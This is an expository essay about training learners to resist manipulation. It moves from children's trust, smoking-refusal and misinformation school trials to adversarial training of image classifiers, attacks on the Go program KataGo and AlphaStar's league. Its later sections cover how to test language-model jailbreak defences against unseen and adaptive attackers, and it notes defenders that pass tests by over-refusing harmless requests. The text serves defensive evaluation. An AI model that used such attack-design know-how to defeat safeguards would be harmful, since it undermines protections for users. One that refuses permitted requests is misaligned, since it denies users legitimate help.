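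Three-year-olds find it especially hard to stop believing what someone tells them. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Jaswal and colleagues in which an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. Children who saw her mark the wrong place with an arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard her name the wrong place kept believing her, so being repeatedly deceived by a speaker wasn't enough to teach them to resist. Children this age may trust speech more than arrows, or those who saw the arrow may have still trusted the adult and decided they had misunderstood it.

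*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* explains that around the age of five, children begin to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a competitive game. Children must make a similar inference about motive to see an advertisement as an attempt to persuade. This is probably harder, because the motive behind a cartoon tiger on a cereal box is less obvious than an opponent's reason to mislead. We therefore can't infer from the game experiments when children see through advertising.

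Holding to a correct judgement against a group is a different problem. In Solomon Asch's task, people compare the lengths of lines after everyone else has given the same wrong answer. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites a version by Walker and Andrade in which 85 per cent of three- to five-year-olds deferred to three classmates, compared with 42 per cent of six- to eight-year-olds.

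Many of these children probably knew the right answer. In another experiment, four-year-olds conformed more when they had to speak in public than when they could point in private. In a third, children repeated adults' wrong answer about which line was longest, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. Some conformity is more than public compliance, since it can last at least a day in six-year-olds. But for a child who gives in while knowing the right answer, practice at saying no out loud may be more useful than lessons in judgement.

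### Early practice at refusing cigarettes

American schools tried such practice in the 1970s, after lessons about lung disease had done little to stop pupils from smoking. Project CLASP, one of the best-known programmes, was developed at Stanford. Alfred McAlister and colleagues published preliminary results in 1980, and *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Pilot Project on Smoking Prevention with Adolescents* (Telch, Killen and colleagues, 1982) reported results over 33 months.

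Teams of five to seven high-school students taught seven 45-minute sessions to seventh graders, who are about 12 years old. A popular teacher picked the team members for their communication skills and appeal to younger pupils. The regular teachers stayed out of the room so pupils would talk freely.

In the first session, pupils publicly promised not to become dependent on tobacco. In the second, they analysed cigarette advertisements and practised replies to them. In the third, they wrote and performed skits about peer pressure. A pupil called "chicken" for refusing a cigarette might answer that smoking just to impress the others would be more cowardly. The later sessions repeated these activities with small changes, and good skits won prizes such as T-shirts and record albums.

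The table shows the share of pupils who said they had smoked in the past week.

| Months after the start | CLASP school | Comparison school |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| 21 | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 33 | 5.1% | 14.8% |

The researchers compared only two schools and did not assign them at random, so the lessons may not explain the threefold difference after nearly three years. Such an effect would be remarkable for about five hours of teaching. The researchers describe the two groups as similar in peer smoking, yet at the outset 57.6 per cent of pupils in the comparison school said that their friends smoked regularly, against 44.6 per cent in the CLASP school. That difference alone could have led to more smoking in the comparison school later.

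The statistical tests also treated every pupil as an independent case, although pupils in one school share friends, teachers and fashions. If ρ measures how alike pupils in the same school are, a group of m pupils carries about as much information as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent pupils. Scheier (2002) found an average ρ of 0.02 for drug use across three prevention trials. At that value, the 353 pupils in the CLASP school count as about 44 and the 217 in the comparison school as about 41. The 11.7-point gap at 21 months then has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

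Even if the programme worked, the skits may not have been the reason. Telch and colleagues suggest that pupils may have learned to resist pressure, but also that the project may have turned smoking into a sign of weakness. In that case, pupils would have had less pressure to resist.

### Larger trials

Hansen and Graham (1991), in *Preventing alcohol, marijuana, and cigarette use among adolescents*, tested these two explanations separately. They randomly assigned junior high schools in Los Angeles and Orange Counties to one of four conditions: practice at refusing offers, lessons correcting pupils' beliefs about how common and acceptable drug use was among their peers, both, or neither. Each component's effect can therefore be estimated by comparing schools that received it with schools that did not, averaging over whether they also received the other.

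A year later, correcting beliefs about peers had reduced the use of alcohol, marijuana and cigarettes. Refusal practice had no significant overall effect on any of them. A summary from Atlantic General's *Preventing Marijuana Use through Establishing Conservative Norms in Adolescents* ranks the combined programme most effective and refusal practice alone least effective. Refusal practice may therefore help pupils who already think refusing is normal, but the ranking doesn't establish that adding it to the other lessons made a real difference.

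The *Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project* (Peterson and colleagues, 2000) followed pupils for much longer. Researchers randomly assigned 40 school districts in Washington state to either a prevention programme or their usual health lessons. The programme ran from third grade, when children are about eight, to tenth grade. The researchers tracked 8,388 children until two years after high school and reached 94 per cent of them at the end.

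*Landmark School-Based 'Social Influences' Smoking-Prevention Program Found Not to Work* (2000), a release from Fred Hutch, the cancer centre that ran the trial, describes the lessons. Third graders performed puppet plays about second-hand smoke, seventh and eighth graders role-played turning down tobacco, and ninth graders re-enacted testimony from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The programme also corrected mistaken beliefs about smoking. More than 99 per cent of the trained teachers taught it, and observers judged that the teachers got the main ideas across in 80 per cent of the lessons observed.

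In twelfth grade, 24.4 per cent of girls in the programme districts smoked every day, compared with 24.7 per cent in the other districts. For boys, the figures were 26.3 and 26.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these differences extend about 5 points in either direction, so the programme could have prevented up to a fifth of daily smoking. But a lasting effect as large as the 10-point gap in Project CLASP is very unlikely.

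The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) argues that this result is impossible to interpret because the researchers didn't report smoking rates before high school or when the programme ended in tenth grade. The objection has some merit, because if the lessons delayed smoking by two years and the effect then faded, continuing them might help, whereas lessons that never worked would need replacing. But the purpose of the trial was to test whether the programme kept young people from smoking in the long run, and the result on that question is clear.

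The teachers may have been the problem. CLASP used admired older students, while Hutchinson used ordinary classroom teachers, and *Social Influences Approach To Smoking* favours peer-led training. A 13-year-old might take a refusal line more seriously from a popular 17-year-old than from a teacher, but the Hutchinson trial can't test this because no district used peer leaders.

Two other American programmes became much more widely known. In D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), police officers teach pupils to refuse drugs. Repeated evaluations and two meta-analyses have found it ineffective, although it resembles several programmes with better results. Life Skills Training combines refusal skills with general skills for managing everyday life. Botvin et al. (2000) report both short-term and longer-term reductions in drug use. Gilbert Botvin developed the programme, so these results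 need independent confirmation. Even if confirmed, they wouldn't show that the refusal practice was responsible, because the programme also teaches the general skills.

Researchers have also tried inoculation against teenage smoking. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) reviews an experiment by Michael Pfau and colleagues in which seventh graders watched videos that raised and answered arguments for smoking. The pupils then faced whatever pressure came along, rather than an attack staged by the researchers. The videos strengthened resistance only among pupils with low self-esteem. By 84 weeks, the videos had no effect on intentions to avoid smoking and only a weak effect on attitudes.

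### Why rehearsal may fail

One possible reason is that practice makes pressure seem common. A pupil who practises refusing cigarettes for a week might conclude that most classmates smoke, and then start smoking to fit in. Hansen and Graham's results support part of this explanation, since correcting beliefs about peers did reduce drug use. But they didn't find the increase in drug use that we would expect if refusal practice strongly encouraged the mistaken belief. And the Hutchinson programme combined refusal practice with correct information about smoking but still had no lasting effect.

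Another possibility is that pupils learn a script. Some programmes taught set replies, such as repeating "no" or adding that smoking causes cancer. These may not help much when a friend says something unexpected or silently holds out the packet. Compton and colleagues quote a 1990 complaint that almost nobody had tested whether people could learn to resist stares and gestures. The CLASP pupils wrote their own skits, which should have made their replies more flexible, but nobody compared improvised practice with fixed lines, so the script explanation is plausible but untested.

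The skill may also fail to transfer from the classroom. Telch and colleagues saw pupils perform well in skits but didn't know whether the pupils used the same replies elsewhere. Donaldson, Graham and Hansen (1994) studied 3,077 fifth graders and found that refusal training did improve the skills it targeted. If children learn how to refuse and still use drugs as often, either the skill doesn't carry over to real offers or they don't want to use it.

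Part of the problem may be that everyone knows the classmate offering a cigarette is acting and is supposed to lose. Refusing in class earns applause or even a prize, while a pupil who refuses a real friend may not be invited to the next party. Of the three explanations, failed transfer fits the trials best, though no trial measured whether pupils used their rehearsed replies when a friend actually offered them something.

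None of these smoking and drug trials reported clear harm from the practice, but they didn't test for over-resistance. A pupil who learned to dismiss friends' advice in general would have counted as a success if he turned down cigarettes, even if he ignored a friend who told him to see a doctor.

### Lessons about misinformation

Trials of misinformation lessons are more informative on this point because several measure belief in both true and false claims. The largest took place in Bihar, India's poorest state. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly assigned whole villages. Half received four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, and the rest received the same number of classes in conversational English.

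The classes covered biased thinking, checking sources and deciding what to share, all with health examples. In a role-play, one pupil played a parent who repeats a false claim at dinner and another played the child who has to respond. The final test contained four true and four false health stories, only two of which had come up in class.

Pupils who took the course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones. Four months later, the advantage was 0.26 for health stories and 0.31 for political stories, which the classes had never covered. The pupils' parents also became better at judging health claims, perhaps because the children brought home handouts and assignments.

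Almost all of the improvement came from disbelieving false stories. Belief in true stories fell slightly at first, but by four months the researchers could no longer detect a drop. However, nearly all the pupils had believed the true health stories to begin with, which could make a higher threshold for belief look like better judgement. Suppose pupils accept 95 per cent of true stories and 50 per cent of false ones. If they only become more suspicious, until they accept 40 per cent of the false ones, signal detection theory predicts they will accept about 92 per cent of the true ones. The gap grows from 45 to 52 points although they are no better at telling true stories from false ones. Some of the improvement in Bihar could therefore be added suspicion, which Amar and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off where people believe almost everything they hear.

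The results of the role-play were less clear. After the course, pupils were less willing to pass on a friend's misinformation, but they still hesitated to correct the friend. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation in other ways, such as volunteering to dispel rumours in a crisis, while girls did not. Amar and colleagues attribute this to norms that discourage girls from taking a public role. Many pupils didn't take up the kind of confrontation they had practised, as the transfer explanation would predict.

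A trial in northern Italy had much worse results. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025) had 2,288 pupils rate Instagram posts about science, half of which were valid. They randomly assigned classes to watch one of three 20-minute videos before this test, or to take the test first. One video taught pupils to check sources in other browser tabs, one explained cognitive biases, and one was an inoculation that described five manipulation techniques, including conspiracy theories and emotional language.

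None of the videos improved pupils' overall accuracy. The inoculation video made pupils trust both valid and invalid posts less, so they became more accurate about invalid posts and less accurate about valid ones, by almost the same amount. This effect emerged in an exploratory analysis and had disappeared at follow-up one to four weeks later, but it is the clearest sign of harm in these school trials.

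The Italian pupils were already very suspicious. Those who hadn't seen a video correctly rejected 77 per cent of invalid posts but accepted only 32 per cent of valid ones. Their d′ was about 0.27, which means they could barely tell the two apart. Amar and colleagues accept extra suspicion in Bihar, but it would have been especially unhelpful for these pupils.

*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) tested Bad News, a game in which players run a fake news operation, with pupils in Sweden. The pupils played for about half an hour and then discussed the tactics with their teacher. Three months later, their ratings of three false tweets and one true tweet had changed no more than those of a comparison group.

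The Swedish researchers didn't test pupils soon after the game, so there may have been an early effect that faded, or no effect at all. The final sample was 459 pupils from one school, less than half the planned number, and only 79 were in the comparison group. The researchers also couldn't fully control how the school assigned classes. The results are weak evidence against a modest effect, but they give no reason to expect a lasting effect.

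| Trial | Training | When tested | Belief in false items | Belief in true items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amar and colleagues | Four 90-minute classes | Within weeks | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Amar and colleagues | Four 90-minute classes | About 4 months | Lower | No clear change |
| Martini and colleagues | Inoculation video | Same lesson | Lower | Lower |
| Nygren and Efimova | Bad News and discussion | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |

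Longer training may work better, but the table doesn't establish this, because the Bihar course also differed in content, teachers and pupils, and had backing from a government agency.

The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. *Prebunking via Induction* reports an experiment in two ninth-grade honours civics classes. Some pupils practised sorting social media posts by the features of misinformation they contained, while others studied the features and took short quizzes. The sorting group later did better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even though the headlines looked quite different from the practice posts. Pupils in that group also became more willing to share credible content. Two honours classes are a small and unusual sample, but the experiment compares two ways of teaching the same material, which most school trials don't.

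### What randomising schools can and cannot show

Randomly assigning schools makes it less likely that one group started out with more smokers or stricter parents, as may have happened in Project CLASP. It also keeps pupils in the comparison group from hearing about the lessons from schoolmates. Peterson and colleagues assigned whole districts to reduce this contact further, but doing so lowers statistical power. With about 210 pupils per district and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.02, their 8,388 children would provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

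Randomisation doesn't show which part of a programme worked. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of their course's content from the effects of its length or the way teachers taught it. Their two groups had teachers from separate pools, so better teaching could account for part of the effect. Chana Schoenberger, who reported on the Bihar trial, writes that a follow-on study in Brazilian schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

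Assigning whole schools to a programme also leaves open whether the pupils changed or their surroundings did. If smoking becomes unfashionable at a school, a pupil may smoke less without being any better at refusing. That is just as good for a head teacher, but not for someone designing a practice opponent, because the pupil may give in as soon as they move to a school where smoking is popular.

None of these school trials varied how hard the practice opponent pushed or how often the opponent was right. The friend with the cigarette in the smoking role-plays was always wrong, and so was the parent at the dinner table in Bihar. Researchers could test the effects of both by randomly assigning schools to two versions of a role-play, one in which the friend always gives bad advice and one in which the friend is right half the time, for instance by urging a pupil to wear a seat belt or to tell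 an adult about a threat. Within each version, half the schools could use a friend who gives up after one refusal and half a friend who keeps trying. Months later, the researchers would need to measure how pupils respond to both good and bad advice from friends.

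## Tests against attackers the learner has not met

A pupil who has practised refusing a cigarette from one classmate may still accept one from somebody who offers it differently. The smoking trials couldn't show whether this happened, because nobody recorded how pupils answered real offers. A computer program is much easier to check, because a tester can freeze it, bring in a new attacker and count how often the attacker wins.

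A learner has overfitted to the attacker it trained against if it resists that attacker but fails against another with the same powers. A classifier that withstands small changes to a picture hasn't overfitted just because it fails when an attacker with greater powers paints over the whole picture.

### How image classifiers weakened their own trainer

The problem became clear in work on image classifiers, where researchers wanted a cheaper attack for training. The cheapest takes a single step. It works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the largest amount allowed, ε:

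altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

A multi-step attack recalculates the gradient at every step, so training against it takes several times longer.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 50-step attack run from ten random starting points. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

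| Attack used in training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, 50-step attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8, from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10, from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16, from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

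Two of these classifiers failed on every image under the stronger attack, though their ordinary accuracy gave no sign of it. Wong and colleagues call this collapse "catastrophic overfitting". It happens suddenly and affects even the training images, so it isn't the usual failure on new data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows one run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed around the 13th pass through the data. Accuracy under the single-step training attack jumped at the same moment, so a designer who tracked only that attack would have seen an improvement.

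Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already explained how this can happen. A classifier can do well against a single-step attack either by resisting all small changes to the image or by making the attack ineffective. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's error at the original image, and training can distort the error there so that the gradient no longer points toward a change that would fool the classifier.

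After training against a single-step attack, Inception v3, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, misclassified 26.6 per cent of images under that attack. Adding a small random move before the step raised the error rate to 64.8 per cent, more than the 58.3 per cent from an attack that took two gradient steps. The gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction for finding a damaging change. Changes calculated on the trained classifier were also less effective against a separate, undefended classifier, fooling it 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for changes calculated on an ordinary Inception v3.

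Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attacks from other classifiers whose weights stay fixed, so the learner can't weaken those attacks. The last column below gives the error rate under the worst of a set of attacks calculated on classifiers not used in training.

| Attacks used to train Inception v3 | Errors, ordinary images | Errors, attack on its own gradient | Errors, worst held-out attack |
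|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and two other classifiers' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and three other classifiers' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Anyone who tested only with the training attack would have picked the second version, which did worse than either ensemble against attacks from outside. Adding a third outside classifier reduced held-out errors by 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to attacks that the learner can't influence, and a little to variety. The ensembles were still vulnerable to multi-step attackers with full access to their weights.

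Self-play with shared weights could give a language model a similar shortcut, because every update to the defender also changes the attacker. The defender's success rate would then rise partly because the attacker was getting worse. Regularly testing the attacker against a frozen copy of the original model would show whether this was happening.

Researchers have since found several ways to prevent the collapse in classifiers. Starting the attack from a random point helps because the plain single-step attack moves each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so the classifier never trains on anything in between. Wong and colleagues also saved some training runs by testing the classifier on a small batch with a multi-step attack and stopping when accuracy fell. They conclude that a weak attacker can be good enough for training, but that testing needs a strong one.

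The explanation is still incomplete. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes and criticizes them for not adequately explaining the mechanism. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training can suffer from the same problem. *SORA* (2026) still included plain single-step training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the collapse.

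### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is the clearest test of overfitting to an attacker. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the score determines the winner, so there is no judge to fool. The defender can also be far better than any human, so general weakness would not explain its defeats.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

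The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for an evaluation of any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished program, so it had its own curriculum, starting against early versions of KataGo and moving to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

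The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, with training that used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule against passing too early.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched version. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker used about 14 per cent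 as much computation as training KataGo by the original estimate, or 10 per cent by a later one.

The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because it has found a position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo had played an enormous number of games without correcting the error, probably because it always played copies of itself that made the same error.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But after the attacker trained further against the new versions, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

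Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The second replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board through local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

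The table shows how new attackers did against each program. The last column compares the total computation used to produce the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the total used to produce the defender.

| Defender | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
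| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure looks high because the transformer itself had little training. Adapting the existing attacker to it took less computation than training the transformer.

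The nine-round defender is the best illustration of overfitting. It beat all of the attackers from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few games in a hundred, so a test against those attackers would have made the training look successful. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. This attacker also captured a ring, though one of a different shape.

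A human can answer all these rings the same way, by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker can capture the ring. An amateur can learn this from one explanation and then defend almost every time. KataGo had seen many examples but seems to have learned each variation separately. So more practice against variations of one trick may not teach a learner the general idea, even when the idea is simple.

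The training did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096. But the nine-round defender became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66 per cent of its games against the KataGo version it started from, with both at 4,096 visits. A language model would show a similar trade-off if it resisted more attacks but gave worse answers to ordinary users.

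Defending against a known attack also took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues see this as a reason to look for faster ways of finding varied attacks, since a large enough collection might eventually cover the weaknesses. They also mention a program by Wu and colleagues (2024) that combines both types of network and handles ring positions better than a conventional one, though it too remains vulnerable.

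### AlphaStar's league of opponents

Both Go papers suggest training against a population of different opponents. DeepMind had done this with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

StarCraft strategies often work like rock, paper, scissors, so a learner that plays only its latest copy can keep switching strategies without improving. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league that regularly saved frozen copies of its players. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 of them.

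Main agents are the players the designers ultimately want to use. Main exploiters train against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters look for strategies that beat everyone in the league. Like the Go attackers, an exploiter doesn't need to be good at the game in general.

Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to a model that imitates human players. The exploiter then has to find a way to win again. Resets like this might also help with language-model attackers, which tend to settle on a few strategies.

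A main agent plays 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15 per cent are against past main exploiters and older main agents that it can no longer beat. To choose among frozen players, the league uses the learner's win rate x against each one:

chance of playing an opponent = f(x) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

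The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against an opponent. It favours opponents that the learner seldom beats, and a larger p strengthens this preference. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents. If the learner beats three candidates 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, the first function gives the most weight to the 10 per cent candidate and the second to the 50 per cent candidate.

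| Learner's win rate | Weight, 1 − x | Share of games | Weight, (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight, x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 33% | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 7% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |

The formula x(1 − x) is the reward variance discussed earlier, so it favors the opponents that are, in theory, best for training. The league uses this formula for main exploiters and struggling main agents because the alternative, (1 − x)^p, gives the most weight to opponents the learner never beats.

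But x(1 − x) gives too few games to a dangerous opponent that is rare. Suppose the league has one exploiter that the learner beats 10 per cent of the time and 99 old players that it beats 90 per cent of the time. Choosing opponents uniformly at random gives the exploiter 1 per cent of the games. So does x(1 − x), because it gives the same weight to win rates of 10 and 90 per cent. The weight 1 − x gives the exploiter 8 per cent, and (1 − x)² gives it 45 per cent. A designer who wants the learner to fix a newly discovered weakness needs something like (1 − x)², at least once the learner has begun to win occasionally.

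Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a simpler version of the game with one map and one pairing of sides. The rating below is an Elo score, as in chess. The last column shows how well the whole league does against other leagues when each league picks its best mix of players. A higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Main agents' rating | Performance of the whole league |
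|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both types of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. However, some test opponents were league exploiters from a full league, which may have favoured agents trained against similar players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed. The ablation doesn't show what the main agents could have achieved with all of that computation.

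A second ablation, with main agents only, varied how they chose opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and mixing it with weighted past opponents reached only slightly more, 1,540. But the mixture reduced forgetting. An agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 71 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under plain self-play. Playing all past opponents equally often, without self-play, prevented forgetting almost as well (69 per cent) but lowered the rating to 1,143. Past opponents mostly preserve old skills, and most of the progress seems to come from self-play.

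AlphaStar's main agents also improved against 17 strategies kept out of the league, such as an early attack with flying units. In anonymous online matches, the final agents won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. But the held-out strategies couldn't adapt to AlphaStar, and the human opponents didn't know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online matches don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. KataGo would probably have done well in such matches too.

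Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a particular goal and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weak points. Exploiters can also be slow to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that one exploiter training period took more than ten days when its researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's setup.

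A league for language models would save old attackers as well as old attacks, because a frozen attacker can still write a new message for each new goal. Safety Self-Play stores individual messages that once worked, and a defender can learn to refuse those without learning much about the strategy behind them.

### Building a sound test for language models

Language models have the same problem as KataGo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A sound test therefore needs attackers that are new to the defender and attackers that can adapt to it.

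The simplest precaution is to hold out whole families of attacks. Suppose a developer has 1,000 attack prompts from ten families and sets aside 100 at random for testing. Nearly every family will appear in both training and testing, so the test measures only how the defender handles new wordings. Setting aside two whole families measures whether resistance carries over to a new strategy. The result can depend on which families are held out. For example, AdvGRPO's defender improved least on the DAN jailbreaks, and Self-RedTeam's gains were least certain against multi-turn attacks.

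It isn't always obvious where one family ends and another begins. Humans see the ring attacks in Go as one trick, but KataGo could resist one ring and lose to the next. Testers should therefore also hold out some variations of familiar strategies. If the defender fails on these variations, it has memorised examples. If it fails only on new families, that suggests it has learned to counter the familiar strategy but not much beyond it.

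Some of the attackers should then train against the finished defender, whose weights stay fixed during the test. They should start from several different points, because an attacker that begins with an old strategy may only find a new version of it. In Go, the gift attack came from an early attacker that hadn't yet learned the ring strategy. The same attackers should also be tested against the undefended model, because if they fail there too, their failure against the defender is very little evidence that it can resist attacks.

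Testers should report the attacker's success rate at several compute budgets and say how many attempts it had. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The final count should use harmful goals that the attacker didn't practise on, since it may have memorised a few messages that worked for the goals it did practise on.

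Each family also needs harmless requests written in the same style, so that testers can calculate d′ for that family and distinguish better judgement from added caution. Some of the adaptive attackers should try to make the defender refuse harmless requests, because otherwise a defender can pass by rejecting anything elaborate.

The results should include performance against the worst family of attacks as well as the average, because a real attacker can choose which attack to use. In a 2017 competition for image classifiers described by Tramèr and colleagues, the winning defence averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy across all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8 per cent on some of them. Another entry scored at least 53.6 per cent against every attack. Which defence was better depends on whether the attackers know which one they face.

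Held-out attackers also lose their value with use. A developer who trains 20 defenders and keeps the one that does best on the held-out families has, in effect, trained on those families. The final test needs families that nobody has used to make any decision about the defender.

The same design works for people, except that a person learns from each attempt, so a tester can't try a hundred attackers on one person as they could on identical copies of a model. Researchers would instead have to assign people at random to different unfamiliar tactics and use only each person's first response.

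### What a finite test can certify

These tests can't prove that a defender is safe, because the next attacker may do something that no tester thought of. Suppose a tester draws ten families at random from all existing families, and the defender resists every one. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is still consistent with as many as about 26 per cent of all families succeeding. Real testers can't draw at random, because they can only use the families they know about.

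Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by the smallest amount of computation that could produce an attacker with a given win rate. For a win rate of one half, this can't exceed the computation used to produce the defender, since a copy of the defender would win half its games. Finding an attacker that took less computation lowers this limit. The ninth-round attacker brought it down to 26 per cent of the defender's computation at 4,096 visits. But failing to find an attacker doesn't establish a minimum, because a better method might produce one with less computation.

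The nine-round defender shows that a failed attack can make a defender look stronger than it is. Against this defender at 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker stopped improving at a win rate of 4 per cent, after 1,401 GPU-days of computation. A tester who had only that attacker might have concluded that the defender was nearly unbeatable at that level of search. The ninth-round attacker, which had used 7,337 GPU-days, won 59 per cent of games under the same conditions.

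Mathematical proof can sometimes do better. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robustness of a small classifier of handwritten digits and proved that 96.8 per cent of its answers would survive any pixel change of up to a tenth of the brightness range. Their strongest attack had put the figure at 97.5 per cent, less than a point too high. But the calculation took too long for larger changes and wasn't feasible for other datasets. It also relied on an exact definition of the allowed changes, and there is no comparable definition for language models because nobody can list every way of rewording a request while keeping its meaning.

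Other guarantees hold only if the attacker's strength is limited. Tramèr and colleagues prove that ensemble training bounds the errors a future attacker can cause if that attacker isn't "much stronger" on average than those used in training. This covers new attackers of similar strength, but a defender's owner usually worries more about stronger ones.

The objection rules out certificates, but testing is still useful. One successful attack shows that a defence doesn't work, and repeated failures give some idea of how much effort an attacker would need. This can help a developer choose between two defenders, provided both face the same attackers with the same resources.

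Even so, a defence may protect less than the effort needed to discover an attack suggests, because once one person discovers the attack, others can reuse it. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, studied the ring attacker's games, learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other players have since used it against several other Go programs.

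## What developers report about models in use

Attackers who target a model that reads email or browses the web can copy one another, as Go players copied the ring attack. By the time the developer hears about a new trick, many people may already be using it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks they find. Most public information about this work comes from company reports and from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

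### Attackers that developers keep updating

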